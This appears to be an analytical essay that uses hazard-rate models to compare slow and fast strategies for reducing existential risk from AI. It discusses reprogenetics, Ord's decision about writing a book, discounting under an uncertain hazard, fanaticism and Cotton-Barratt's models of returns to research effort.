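The formula also works with forecasts whose hazard changes over time. On Kokotajlo's figures by presidential term, the chance that AI has not yet matched top experts is 72% in January 2029, 37% in January 2033 and 24% in January 2037. A project that is equally likely to be ready on each of those dates has a 44% chance of finishing in time.

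If the hazard rate is a constant *h* and the lead time is exactly *L* years, the sum becomes much simpler. The deadline has to stay away for *L* years in a row, and each year it does so with probability 1 − *h*. The chance of finishing in time is therefore:

*(1 − h)^L*

| Yearly hazard | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
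| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Doubling the lead time squares the chance of finishing in time. At a hazard of 5% a year, a 20-year strategy has a chance of 0.36, and a 40-year strategy has 0.36 × 0.36, or 0.13. Delays reduce the chance by a larger proportion when the hazard is high. If a plan meant to take 10 years has a NASA-sized overrun, its chance falls from 0.60 to 0.45 with a hazard of 5%, but from 0.35 to 0.19 with a hazard of 10%. Speeding up a single stage can raise the chance considerably. At 5%, halving the 10 years of laboratory work for reprogenetics would raise its chance from 0.24 to 0.31, even though the children would take just as long to grow up.

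*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that survival is memoryless only under a constant hazard, meaning that after ten uneventful years, the chance of surviving another ten is the same as it was at the start. In Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts the hazard eventually falls, so the table, which assumes a constant hazard, is only a first approximation. If we don't know the hazard, the table understates the chance of surviving long lead times.

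### Benson-Tilsen's model and the gain from starting sooner

Benson-Tilsen's model applies the formula to a plan for making AI safe, in which somebody develops a way to amplify human intelligence and the amplified people then work on alignment. In the model, there is no chance of solving alignment in the first 20 years. The ten research stages come after that, and the time they take follows an Erlang distribution. The whole plan takes 40 years on average, and the hazard rate for AGI is 5% a year.

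If the method exists by year 5, the 20-year wait ends in year 25. The chance that AGI has not arrived by then is 0.95²⁵, or 0.277. Each research stage then has a chance of about 0.907 of ending before AGI arrives, so the chance of getting through all ten is 0.907¹⁰, or about 0.377. Multiplying the two gives:

0.277 × 0.377 ≈ 0.10

If the method exists only by year 10, the chance is about 0.08. It falls to about 0.06 for year 15 and 0.05 for year 20. Benson-Tilsen reports the differences between these chances, which are the reductions in existential risk from having the method sooner:

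| Start | Instead of | Yearly hazard | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 10 | 5% | 0.023 |
| Year 5 | Year 15 | 5% | 0.042 |
| Year 10 | Year 15 | 5% | 0.018 |
| Year 10 | Year 20 | 5% | 0.032 |
| Year 10 | Year 15 | 3% | 0.031 |

An earlier start makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived after the earlier finishing date and before the later one. Benson-Tilsen's general formula adds up the probability of exactly that:

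*gain = sum over t of P(plan takes t years) × P(AGI arrives between s₁ + t and s₂ + t)*

where *s₁* is the earlier start and *s₂* the later one. He also offers a shortcut. If the plan would finish *n* years sooner, and AGI has a probability *f* of arriving in each year around that time, the gain is about *f* × *n*. Suppose AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years. Starting five years sooner is then worth about five percentage points, multiplied by the chance that the plan takes less than a century.

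This shortcut explains an example in the *FAQ*, where saving the world in year 40 rather than year 50 averts about 5 percentage points of risk with a 5% annual hazard. The probability of AGI arriving in that decade is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.052. With a 10% hazard the gain is only about 1 point, because AGI would probably have arrived long before year 40. Benson-Tilsen thinks even 1 point is very valuable, and he is right if gaining it takes no more resources than averting the same amount of risk in other ways.

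The gains in his model rise as AGI becomes less imminent, as he writes, but only up to a point. Repeating his comparison of years 10 and 15 gives a gain of 0.035 with a 2% hazard and 0.030 with a 1% hazard. At the lower hazard, the plan will probably finish in time anyway, so a few years' delay is less likely to matter. People with moderately long timelines therefore have the most to gain from speeding up a 40-year plan.

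The results depend on some generous assumptions, most of which Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. He assumes that AGI is certain to cause ruin unless the plan succeeds, and that the amplified people will solve alignment if they have long enough. Suppose instead that AGI without the plan has only an even chance of ending in ruin, and that the amplified people have a 60% chance of ever solving alignment. The gain from moving the start from year 10 to year 5 then shrinks to:

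0.023 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.007

That is still 0.7 percentage points of existential risk. However, he also notes that it may not be possible to bring the method forward by five years. The model counts time from when the method exists, not from when a funder pays for it. If the laboratory work would take 10 years, reaching year 5 means doing it in half the time, which money alone may not achieve.

### When nobody knows the hazard rate

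Suppose one planner is sure that the hazard rate is 5% a year. Another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Both expect 5% on average, but they should come to quite different conclusions about slow strategies:

| Lead time | Hazard known to be 5% | Even chance of 1% or 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 10 years | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 20 years | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 40 years | 0.13 | 0.35 |

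The uncertainty makes almost no difference to the 5-year strategy, but it makes the 40-year strategy nearly three times as likely to finish in time. The chance of getting through 40 years is 0.67 if the hazard is 1% and 0.02 if it is 9%, which averages to about 0.35. Even a hazard far above 9% would barely lower that average, because 0.02 is already close to zero.

If the deadline has not arrived after 40 years, the second planner can be 97% sure that the hazard was 1% all along. The effective hazard has by then fallen from 5% to about 1.3%, a change that a single constant rate can't represent.

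The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in interest rates (*Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, 1998). He considered how to value benefits centuries away, such as those of slowing climate change, when nobody knows what interest rate will apply. His main idea was to average the discount factors, not the rates. A discount factor is what a pound paid in some future year is worth today. A high rate shrinks that value to almost nothing within a century or two, so the scenarios with high rates drop out of the average and the lowest rate determines the result.

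Economists argued about this for years. Christian Gollier pointed out that if we average an investment's future value instead of the present value of its payoff, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible one. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, credit later work by Gollier and Weitzman with resolving the puzzle. The puzzle doesn't arise for the chance of finishing in time, because the rules of probability determine what to average. The overall chance is the average of the chances under each possible hazard rate, weighted by how likely each rate is.

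The biologist Peter Sozou had applied this to hazards directly in 1998. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, he considered an animal or a person who might lose a future reward and doesn't know the hazard rate. Weighting each possible rate by its probability makes the discount steep at first and gentler later. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a general version. If the possible rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers, with mean *m*, the chance of getting through *t* years is:

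*(1 + mt/n)^(−n)*

When *n* is small, the possible rates are widely spread. With a mean of 5% and *n* = 1, the chance of getting through 40 years is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, close to the second planner's figure. As *n* grows, the spread narrows and the chance approaches its value for a known rate.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on that spread. Anchugina and colleagues use an example in which annual hazards of 1%, 2% and 3% are equally likely. The average chance of finishing a 40-year strategy in time is then about 47%, against 45% for a known hazard of 2%, so the uncertainty hardly matters. For a larger benefit, a planner needs to take seriously the possibility that the hazard is very low for decades, and the rapid AI progress of 2026 makes that harder. But even a small probability of a low hazard matters a lot over long periods. If the planner gives the 1% hazard a 10% chance and the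 9% hazard a 90% chance, a 40-year strategy still has about a 9% chance of finishing in time, and three quarters of that comes from the 1% hazard.

The same reasoning applies to disagreement among experts. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) recounts that in 2001 Weitzman applied his method to the opinions of 2,160 economists about the right discount rate. This reasoning supports Ord's suggestion of averaging AI forecasters' probabilities. Averaging their hazard rates and then compounding the result would make slow strategies look worse than they are.

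Uncertainty about later decades doesn't reduce a danger that we are sure of now. Weitzman notes that a known interest rate in the near future still discounts everything that comes after it. If the hazard were certain to be 15% a year for the next five years, every strategy with a lead time of at least five years would keep at most 44% of its value, whatever happened later. Ord's long-tailed distribution already includes his uncertainty about the hazard, so a planner who reads the chance of survival from it shouldn't correct for that uncertainty again.

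### When fast AI progress shortens both

Benson-Tilsen's model assumes that AGI arrives independently of how long the plan takes. In reality, the same AI progress that brings the deadline closer could also do part of the strategy's work. Imagine a 20-year strategy with a hazard of 5% a year, which has a chance of 0.36. Now suppose that AI progress speeds up, doubling the hazard to 10% and doubling the speed of every stage that AI can help with:

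| How much of the 20 years AI can shorten | New lead time | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 years | 0.35 |
| Half of it | 15 years | 0.21 |
| None of it | 20 years | 0.12 |

The first strategy loses almost none of its chance of success, because it has half as many years to get through and each is about twice as dangerous. The last one loses two thirds of its chance. In Benson-Tilsen's model, half the time is a wait that AI can't shorten. If AI doubled the hazard and also doubled the speed of the ten research stages, the chance of success with a method ready in year 5 would fall from about 10% to under 3%. Fast AI progress therefore makes reprogenetics less likely to succeed in time, even if AI is very good at helping with the research.

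The timing of AI's help also matters. Suppose a strategy needs 12 years of work at today's pace, and the deadline is six years away. AI makes no difference for the first four years and then makes research five times as fast. If AI can speed up all of the work, the strategy finishes after 5.6 years, just before the deadline. But if three of the 12 years are a clinical trial that AI can't shorten and that has to come last, the strategy finishes after eight years. If the trial could come first, the strategy would again finish after 5.6 years, which is a reason to start as early as possible on stages that can't be sped up.

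Lead times and deadlines don't always move in the same direction. Forethought describes a scenario in which full automation of AI research comes later than 2027, and AI assistance has already begun to speed up science by then. A later deadline could thus shorten lead times by leaving more years to use helpful AI. Short timelines can also lengthen a project, since funders who expect AGI soon may refuse to pay for it. But short timelines could reduce the lead time for a treaty. Governments that have put off an agreement for ten years might conclude one within months if an AI nearly caused a disaster.

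A planner can estimate the lead time separately for each scenario, work out the chance of finishing in time in each, and average those chances, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. How much this changes the result depends on the case. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall in year 6 or year 30, and the lead time is 5 years in the first case and 25 in the second. The strategy finishes in time in both cases. Someone who treated the lead time and the deadline as independent would give it only a 75% chance, because they would include an impossible combination, a 25-year lead time with a deadline in year 6.

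With smoother hazards, assuming that the hazard and the lead time are independent may barely change the overall chance of finishing in time, even though the chances within each scenario are badly wrong. Suppose slow and fast AI progress are equally likely, with a 5% annual hazard and a 20-year lead time if progress is slow, and a 10% annual hazard and a 10-year lead time if it is fast. The correct overall chance is 35.4%, and assuming independence gives 35.7%. But it also gives a 24% chance if progress is fast, when the true figure is 35%, and a 48% chance if progress is slow, when the true figure is 36%. This error matters whenever success is worth more in one scenario than in the other.

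## Comparing a slow strategy with a faster one

### The break-even rule

To compare a slow strategy with a fast one that costs the same, we multiply each one's chance of finishing in time by its payoff, meaning its value if it does finish in time. The slow strategy wins when:

*slow chance × slow payoff > fast chance × fast payoff*

Dividing both sides by the slow chance and the fast payoff gives the break-even rule:

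*slow payoff ÷ fast payoff > fast chance ÷ slow chance*

Suppose the fast strategy has a 90% chance of finishing in time and the slow one has a 30% chance. The slow strategy is then the better choice only if its benefit is more than three times as large (0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3). If finishing the fast one would lower existential risk by half a percentage point, finishing the slow one would have to lower it by more than 1.5 points. A planner can use this rule without putting a number on either benefit, as long as they can judge roughly how many times larger one is than the other.

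With a constant hazard rate, the required ratio depends only on how many more years the slow strategy takes:

| Yearly hazard | 5 extra years | 10 extra years | 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 5.1 | 26 |

These ratios are too low if the slow strategy also ties people up for longer. Someone could complete six two-year projects in the time that one 12-year project takes. At a hazard of 5% a year, the chance of finishing in time falls from 0.90 for the first short project to 0.54 for the sixth, and the six chances add up to about 4.25. The 12-year project also has a 0.54 chance, so its payoff must be nearly eight times that of one short project to match all six, compared with 1.7 times to match only the first. Few people have six equally good short projects available, so the right figure will usually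 lie between the two.

### Ord's calculation for a book

After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord came to think that there was no time to write another. He explains in his essay for Forethought why he now considers that argument weaker than it seemed. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The share of the book's value that remains is:

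1 − 0.20 = 0.80

Compared with a fast strategy that is certain to finish, the book's payoff has to be only 1.25 times as large.

The answer changes considerably with other people's timelines. Greenblatt thought there was a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. If he took that as the deadline, the book would keep half its value and need more than twice the payoff to beat the faster strategy. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and thinks a book could do nothing useful after that, should not start one now.

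Even on Ord's own timelines, 80% is probably a little high, because a book can keep doing good after its fifth year. Ord still meets people who work on the biggest risks because they read *The Precipice*. By his forecast, the chance that transformative AI is still ahead falls from about 80% in 2031 to 50% in 2038. A book that did its good evenly over those seven years would keep about 64% of its value. Readers who change careers because of it also need time to become useful, which lowers the figure further.

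### How often a slow option stays best

More generally, Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would remain their best option about half the time once they had taken AI timelines into account. His reason is that the best option is quite often several times better than the second best.

The break-even rule helps check whether these two claims are consistent. On Ord's forecast, a 10-year project has about a 57% chance of finishing in time. Compared with work that produces results almost immediately, a 5-year project needs 1.25 times the payoff and a 10-year project about 1.75 times. An option several times better than its rivals would easily exceed these ratios, so if the risk of finishing too late were the only problem, "half the time" would look too pessimistic. But Ord also allows for AI safety being more neglected now than it will be later,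 which favours fast work. If that doubled the value of fast work, the required ratios would rise to 2.5 and 3.5. The "half the time" guess would then be right only if, in roughly half of the cases where a slow option starts out on top, it is about three times as good as the best fast option.

Ord gives no data on how large these gaps are. They may be larger than his wording suggests, since someone's second-best option could also be slow, and their best fast option might be only their fourth or fifth choice.

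However, estimation errors can make slow projects look better than they are. If two projects are equally good, and a planner's estimate of each is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, the errors will differ half the time, making one project look nine times better than the other. Errors are probably larger for slow projects, because people have to guess further ahead, so slow projects are more likely to reach the top of the list by mistake. If a research field looks four times as valuable as the best fast option, a planner should therefore expect its real advantage to be smaller.

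### What past successes can show

Ord draws his evidence that slow projects can be highly valuable from three he knows well. The first is Giving What We Can, which he launched with the philosopher Will MacAskill after realising how much good he could do by donating much of his income. He estimates that its members have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. The second is his book *The Precipice*, which he hesitated to write because he feared that AGI was too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done. The third is the field of AI governance. Ten years ago Ord didn't understand what the scholar Allan Dafoe meant by the term, but many governments now want to hire people who work on it.

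Ord is partly judging his own successes, and people who were unmoved by *The Precipice* have little reason to tell him so. Some members of Giving What We Can would have donated anyway, and rapid AI progress would probably have drawn people into AI governance without Dafoe, though perhaps later and with less preparation. We also know now that transformative AI didn't arrive before these projects could produce results. Two of them began when AGI looked much further away, so they are a poor guide to the odds that a project begun in 2026 will produce results in time.

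But the multiplier for Giving What We Can would still be large if nine in ten of its more than 10,000 members would have given just as much without it, because it would have added over 1,000 donors. A bigger gap in the evidence is that we don't know how many similar projects failed. If one founder in a hundred achieves 1,000 times what they could have done alone, and the other 99 achieve nothing, the average is still ten times what each could have done alone. If only one in 2,000 succeeds on that scale, the average is half. Ord's examples are compatible with either success rate, so they show only that very large payoffs are possible.

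### Value that doesn't depend on finishing

Early donations from Giving What We Can members would have helped people even if AI had transformed the world in 2015. We should add such early benefits to a slow strategy's value without multiplying them by the chance that the strategy finishes in time.

This can reverse a close decision. Suppose a slow strategy has a 30% chance of lowering existential risk by 2 points, and a fast one has a 90% chance of lowering it by 0.8 points:

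Slow: 0.30 × 2 = 0.60

Fast: 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72

The fast strategy is better. But if the slow one also lowered the risk by 0.2 points in its first few years, whatever happened later, its total would be 0.80 and the slow strategy would be better.

Reprogenetics would have some benefits before any enhanced child grew up. In the discussion under the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen explains that making eggs from stem cells would spare women a painful and expensive egg retrieval, and would let some people have genetic children who currently can't. Nearly the same technology could reduce children's risk of disease. These are good reasons to develop it, but they hardly affect existential risk. A funder who cares only about that risk should leave them out of the comparison, while one who wants to do good in general should include them, along with the ordinary benefits of the faster strategy.

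Skills and results can also keep their value when plans change. A researcher who abandons a book on AI policy after three years can turn the finished chapters into briefings, and a stem cell laboratory can move from reprogenetics to infertility research. Someone who has spent ten years rising through one ministry may find it harder to use that experience elsewhere. When two slow strategies look equally good, this is a reason to choose the one that would leave more usable skills and results if it stopped halfway.

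### Strategies that finish but don't work

Fast strategies are sometimes more likely to fail even if they meet their deadlines. Benson-Tilsen writes in the *FAQ* that he would probably join an effort to raise adults' intelligence if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because the results would come much sooner. But he thinks reprogenetics is more likely to work.

Suppose the hazard is 5% a year, an adult method would take 10 years and has a 10% chance of working, and reprogenetics would take 28 years and has a 60% chance. The chances of finishing in time and working are then:

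Adult method: 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06

Reprogenetics: 0.24 × 0.60 ≈ 0.14

The adult method is two and a half times as likely to finish in time, but reprogenetics is more than twice as likely to succeed overall. These success rates are invented, and raising the adult method's rate to 30% would reverse the conclusion.

A commenter on *New cause area* argues that working directly on AI alignment is more tractable than the highly indirect plan of creating people who might then solve it. Each extra step does add a chance of failure, but the comparison also depends on what direct work would achieve. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen compares solving alignment within 15 years to the ancient Greeks getting to the moon in that time. If he is right, direct work would achieve almost nothing, and almost any slow strategy with a real chance of success is better. The commenter probably thinks present researchers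 have a fair chance, in which case the long wait counts heavily against reprogenetics.

### Would raising human intelligence reduce the risk?

Raising human intelligence could also work as intended and still make AI more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen argues both sides in *HIA and X-risk part 1* and *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification). He assumes that the technology would be open to everyone, since he thinks reserving it for people of good character would be neither feasible nor fair.

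One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments for raising human intelligence is the reversal test, taken from Bostrom's work on enhancement. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce existential risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably help. Benson-Tilsen admits this isn't proof, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* contains a good reply. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a sudden rise in intelligence could weaken society's control over dangerous technology, even if a higher level would be safer in the long run.

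His argument about ideas is stronger. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to make an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits humanity. People trying to build AGI can also learn from repeated failures, whereas the first AGI has to be safe on the first try. *HIA and X-risk part 1* concludes that extra brainpower would help people achieve good outcomes more than cause bad ones.

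The case against is that alignment, though short of ideas, may not be the field that gains most from cleverer people. Exploratory research towards AGI also depends on difficult ideas, and it is hard to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers. AGI researchers can run many experiments in parallel and combine whatever works, while alignment researchers can't yet experiment on an AGI. Alignment research also takes patience and wisdom, which IQ tests measure poorly. Regulation depends largely on persuading adults who are already alive and mostly won't be enhanced. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that even if AGI research and alignment research sped up equally, AGI would probably still be built before alignment was solved, and it would be built sooner.

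As rough evidence that intelligence may do little for strategic judgement, a commenter under that essay notes that millions of people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This suggests that most enhanced people would work on something other than AI risk, and some of them on AGI. But alignment might need only a few hundred people of extraordinary ability. If so, the good they do could outweigh the harm done by a much larger number of moderately enhanced AGI researchers.

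Nobody has measured any of these effects, so a planner has to put a probability on the whole strategy backfiring. Suppose raising human intelligence has a 60% chance of lowering existential risk by 10 points and a 40% chance of raising it by 8:

(0.60 × 10) − (0.40 × 8) = 2.8

If the two chances were equal, the payoff would be only 1 point. That small change of opinion lowers the payoff as much as cutting the chance of finishing in time by almost two thirds. If the chances were 40% and 60%, the payoff would be negative, and the best outcome would be for the strategy to finish too late.

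Some of the harm could also come early. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that AI developers might hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them, and that governments might hurry too if a rival country were enhancing its citizens. This rush could begin long before the children were old enough to help. A planner who discounts the whole payoff because it comes late would then discount this harm too heavily and make the strategy look better than it is.

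### When a chance is too small to act on

Under the break-even rule, a large enough payoff can make a strategy the better choice however small its chance of finishing in time. Many people find this hard to accept when the numbers become extreme. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a vast good can always outweigh a certain smaller good. Tarsney illustrates the problem in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) with a choice between a guaranteed very good future for all life on Earth, lasting hundreds of millions of years, and a gamble that has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better future and otherwise kills everyone at once. A fanatic would take the gamble if the better future were good enough.

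This conclusion is hard to avoid. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living on, and dies that night.

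Anyone who rejects the final ticket must either refuse one of the trades or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a trade timid, because it means that no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny extra risk. They call accepting every trade reckless. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that refusing to be fanatical has further drawbacks, for example that the value of a gamble today could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

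A simpler response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and his contemporary Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. But a lottery can consist entirely of unlikely outcomes, and *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that we shouldn't ignore all of them, so this approach needs some way to tell which ones matter. A related problem, according to a *Summary* of Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), is that nobody has a rule for how finely to divide the possibilities. In its example, extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 falls below any sensible threshold, but extinction from a pandemic this century doesn't.

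A slow strategy with a 10% chance of finishing in time raises none of these problems. That chance is 1,000 times Buffon's threshold, and people routinely act on such chances when they apply for jobs or accept treatment for a serious illness. The payoff required is also far smaller. To match the expected value of a fast strategy with a 90% chance, the slow strategy needs a payoff only nine times as large. In the devil's game, the probability falls to 10% after about 2,300 trades, when the prize is a number of years with about 2,300 zeros.

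One person can change the chance of success only by a tiny amount. In the *Summary*, Kosonen estimates that giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the chance of extinction from AI this century by about 1 in 10 billion. The same is true of a donor to a fast strategy, so the small size of the effect is no reason to prefer fast strategies to slow ones. Tarsney compares such choices to voting, where the preferred candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning and one vote raises it slightly.

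Whether to ignore such small changes is a separate dispute. Kosonen imagines an asteroid approaching Earth and many cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. Someone who ignored every small chance would launch none of them, although launching them all would almost certainly save the planet. She therefore suggests considering the chance that everyone's combined efforts will succeed. A commenter on the *Summary* objects that donors choose only their own actions, so it is unclear why this combined chance should matter to them. If the objection is right, people who ignore small changes in probability have a reason to choose work with more certain benefits than reducing existential risk, but they still have no reason to favour a fast way of reducing that risk over a slow one.

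When both strategies aim at the same risk, the slow one needs some minimum chance of finishing to be worth choosing, because it can't remove more risk than exists. Suppose the total existential risk is 20%, and a fast strategy has a 90% chance of lowering it by half a percentage point, for an expected gain of 0.45 points. A slow strategy that would eliminate the risk completely needs more than a 2.25% chance of finishing (0.45 ÷ 20) to do better. With a 10% chance, it would have to lower the risk by more than 4.5 points. A book is unlikely to do that, but a method that produced many people able to solve alignment might. With a 1% chance, even a strategy that would eliminate the risk has an expected gain of only 0.2 points, so the fast strategy is better.

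## Adjusting for how much other work each scenario will receive

The break-even rule assumes that a strategy completed before the deadline does the same amount of good whether the deadline is early or late. But a problem with an early deadline will have received less work, and effort usually does more good on a neglected problem. Suppose 500 people work on AI alignment each year. They will put in another 2,000 person-years if the deadline is 4 years away, and 20,000 if it is 40 years away. One extra person-year is a ten times larger share of the total when the deadline is early. Whether it is also ten times as valuable depends on how quickly returns diminish.

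### From unknown difficulty to logarithmic returns

In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt argues that the chance of solving a problem like alignment rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Cotton-Barratt models each problem as having a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of work needed to solve it. We can estimate this amount fairly well for giving every child a laptop, but for writing down human values precisely, we may not know it even to the nearest factor of ten.

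He suggests a test for this kind of ignorance: no tenfold range of difficulties should seem more than about 30% likely to contain the true one. The simplest way to represent it is to treat every tenfold range as equally likely, within some plausible limits. Suppose alignment will take at least 100 years of one researcher's work and at most a million. That gives four tenfold ranges, each with a 25% probability:

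| Total effort by the deadline (researcher-years) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The step from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years adds as much to the chance of success as the step from 100,000 to a million. If *x* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *y* the highest, the chance of success with a total effort of *z* is:

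*ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)*

Each doubling of the effort adds the same amount, about 7.5 percentage points in this example. To find what one more unit of work adds, we differentiate with respect to *z*:

*1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))*

Since ln(y/x) doesn't change as people do more work, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*z*. With ten times as much total effort, an extra year of work is worth a tenth as much.

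Here *z* is all the work that people will have done by the deadline, including work they haven't started yet. An extra year matters only if everyone else's work would otherwise fall just short, and it can fill that gap whether it comes first or last. Two commenters on Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project disagreed about whether timing matters. One argued for starting soon, because an early researcher does a larger share of the total. The other replied that whoever makes the easy discoveries first leaves only hard ones for others, so the effects cancel. The reply is right if we know the deadline, but if we don't, an extra year of work still counts for more in the scenarios where the total will be small.

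### The first model: work that attracts no other work

Cotton-Barratt used this result in 2015 to compare safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. In his first model, extra work has no effect on how much work other people do. The value of early-AI work divided by the value of late-AI work is then:

*(p early ÷ p late) × (n early ÷ n late) × (r late ÷ r early)*

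The probability of each scenario is *p*. The relevance of present work, *n*, is how useful a year of work is now compared with a year of work just before AI arrives. The total effort by the deadline is *r*. The late scenario's *r* goes in the numerator because each extra unit of effort is less valuable when the total is larger.

He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Going by their medians, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and late AI would receive 10 times as much total effort:

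0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra year of work aimed at early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as one aimed at late AI, even though they thought late AI more than four times as likely.

The formula for the value of an extra unit of work also contains ln(y/x), which is larger if we know less about the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt left this factor out because he expected it to be small. Even if the plausible difficulties spanned six orders of magnitude for late AI and three for early AI, it would change the ratio only by a factor of two.

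He also warns against averaging uncertain totals. Suppose the early scenario is equally likely to receive 100 or 1,000 researcher-years. The average is 550, but the value of extra work depends on 1/*r*, which averages 0.0055, the same as for a certain total of about 180. Because hardly anyone may work on the problem, extra work is worth more than it would be if the total were certain to be 550.

### The second model: work that attracts more work

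Early work can also recruit people and attract funding. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, the work on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline, and raising the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on.

Imagine a field that has done 100 researcher-years of work and will have done 10,000 by the deadline. One extra year now becomes 100 extra years by then. Each of those is worth only 1/10,000 (leaving out the constant), so together they are worth 1/100. If the deadline came later and the field reached a million researcher-years, the extra year would become 10,000 years, each worth a millionth, and the answer would again be 1/100. Only the work done so far matters. The ratio becomes:

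*(p early ÷ p late) × (h late ÷ h early)*

where *h* is the past work on each problem. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much:

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this model, work aimed at late AI was worth about one and a half times as much as work aimed at early AI.

Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions. Real work attracts some other work, so the first model is too favourable to early AI. But fields eventually stop growing exponentially, and some of their growth would have happened regardless of earlier work, so the second is too favourable to late AI. He expected the true figure to lie between 0.66 and 3.3. Neither kind of work would then be hundreds of times better than the other, and an unusually good opportunity aimed at one scenario would often beat a typical opportunity aimed at the other.

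The second model also treats the two problems as separate, though a researcher who comes to work on early AI can keep working if AI doesn't arrive early. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure which way this would move the answer.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The two models bracket the answer only if the estimates that go into them are about right, and his colleagues' estimates varied a great deal:

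| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total effort by the deadline, late ÷ early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past effort, late ÷ early | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Eight people estimated the probabilities after a discussion, but only five estimated each of the other inputs, and they did so without a discussion. Combining the most extreme answers gives results from 0.12 to 153 in the first model and from 0.17 to 17 in the second. These combinations mix different people's opinions, so perhaps nobody held them. But Cotton-Barratt notes that replacing one person's estimates with another's could turn a clear preference for early-AI work into a clear preference for late-AI work.

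Because the models were so uncertain, he also considered whether people were likely to neglect early AI for other reasons. People like concrete, nearby problems, which would draw them towards early AI. But they also hate looking silly, and someone who spends 20 years preparing for a 1% chance will almost certainly seem to have wasted that time. He thought the fear of embarrassment was probably stronger. By 2026 that fear may instead push people towards early AI in some circles, as the funders' objection to reprogenetics suggests.

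### How much rests on logarithmic returns

Some evidence suggests that research has logarithmic returns, in which case results should arrive at a steady rate when resources grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found this pattern in the number of first-rate scientific discoveries. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has also stayed roughly constant while spending has grown exponentially, though there may be other reasons for that.

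Young fields may behave differently. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. AI safety was a new field in 2015. With square-root returns, the value of extra work is proportional to 1/√*z*, so ten times as much total effort makes it only about 3.2 times less valuable. The first model then gives:

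0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 ≈ 1.1

The advantage of early-AI work almost disappears, which shows how much the factor of 3.3 depends on one assumption. This isn't a reason to prefer square-root returns, because counting contributors is a rough way to measure progress.

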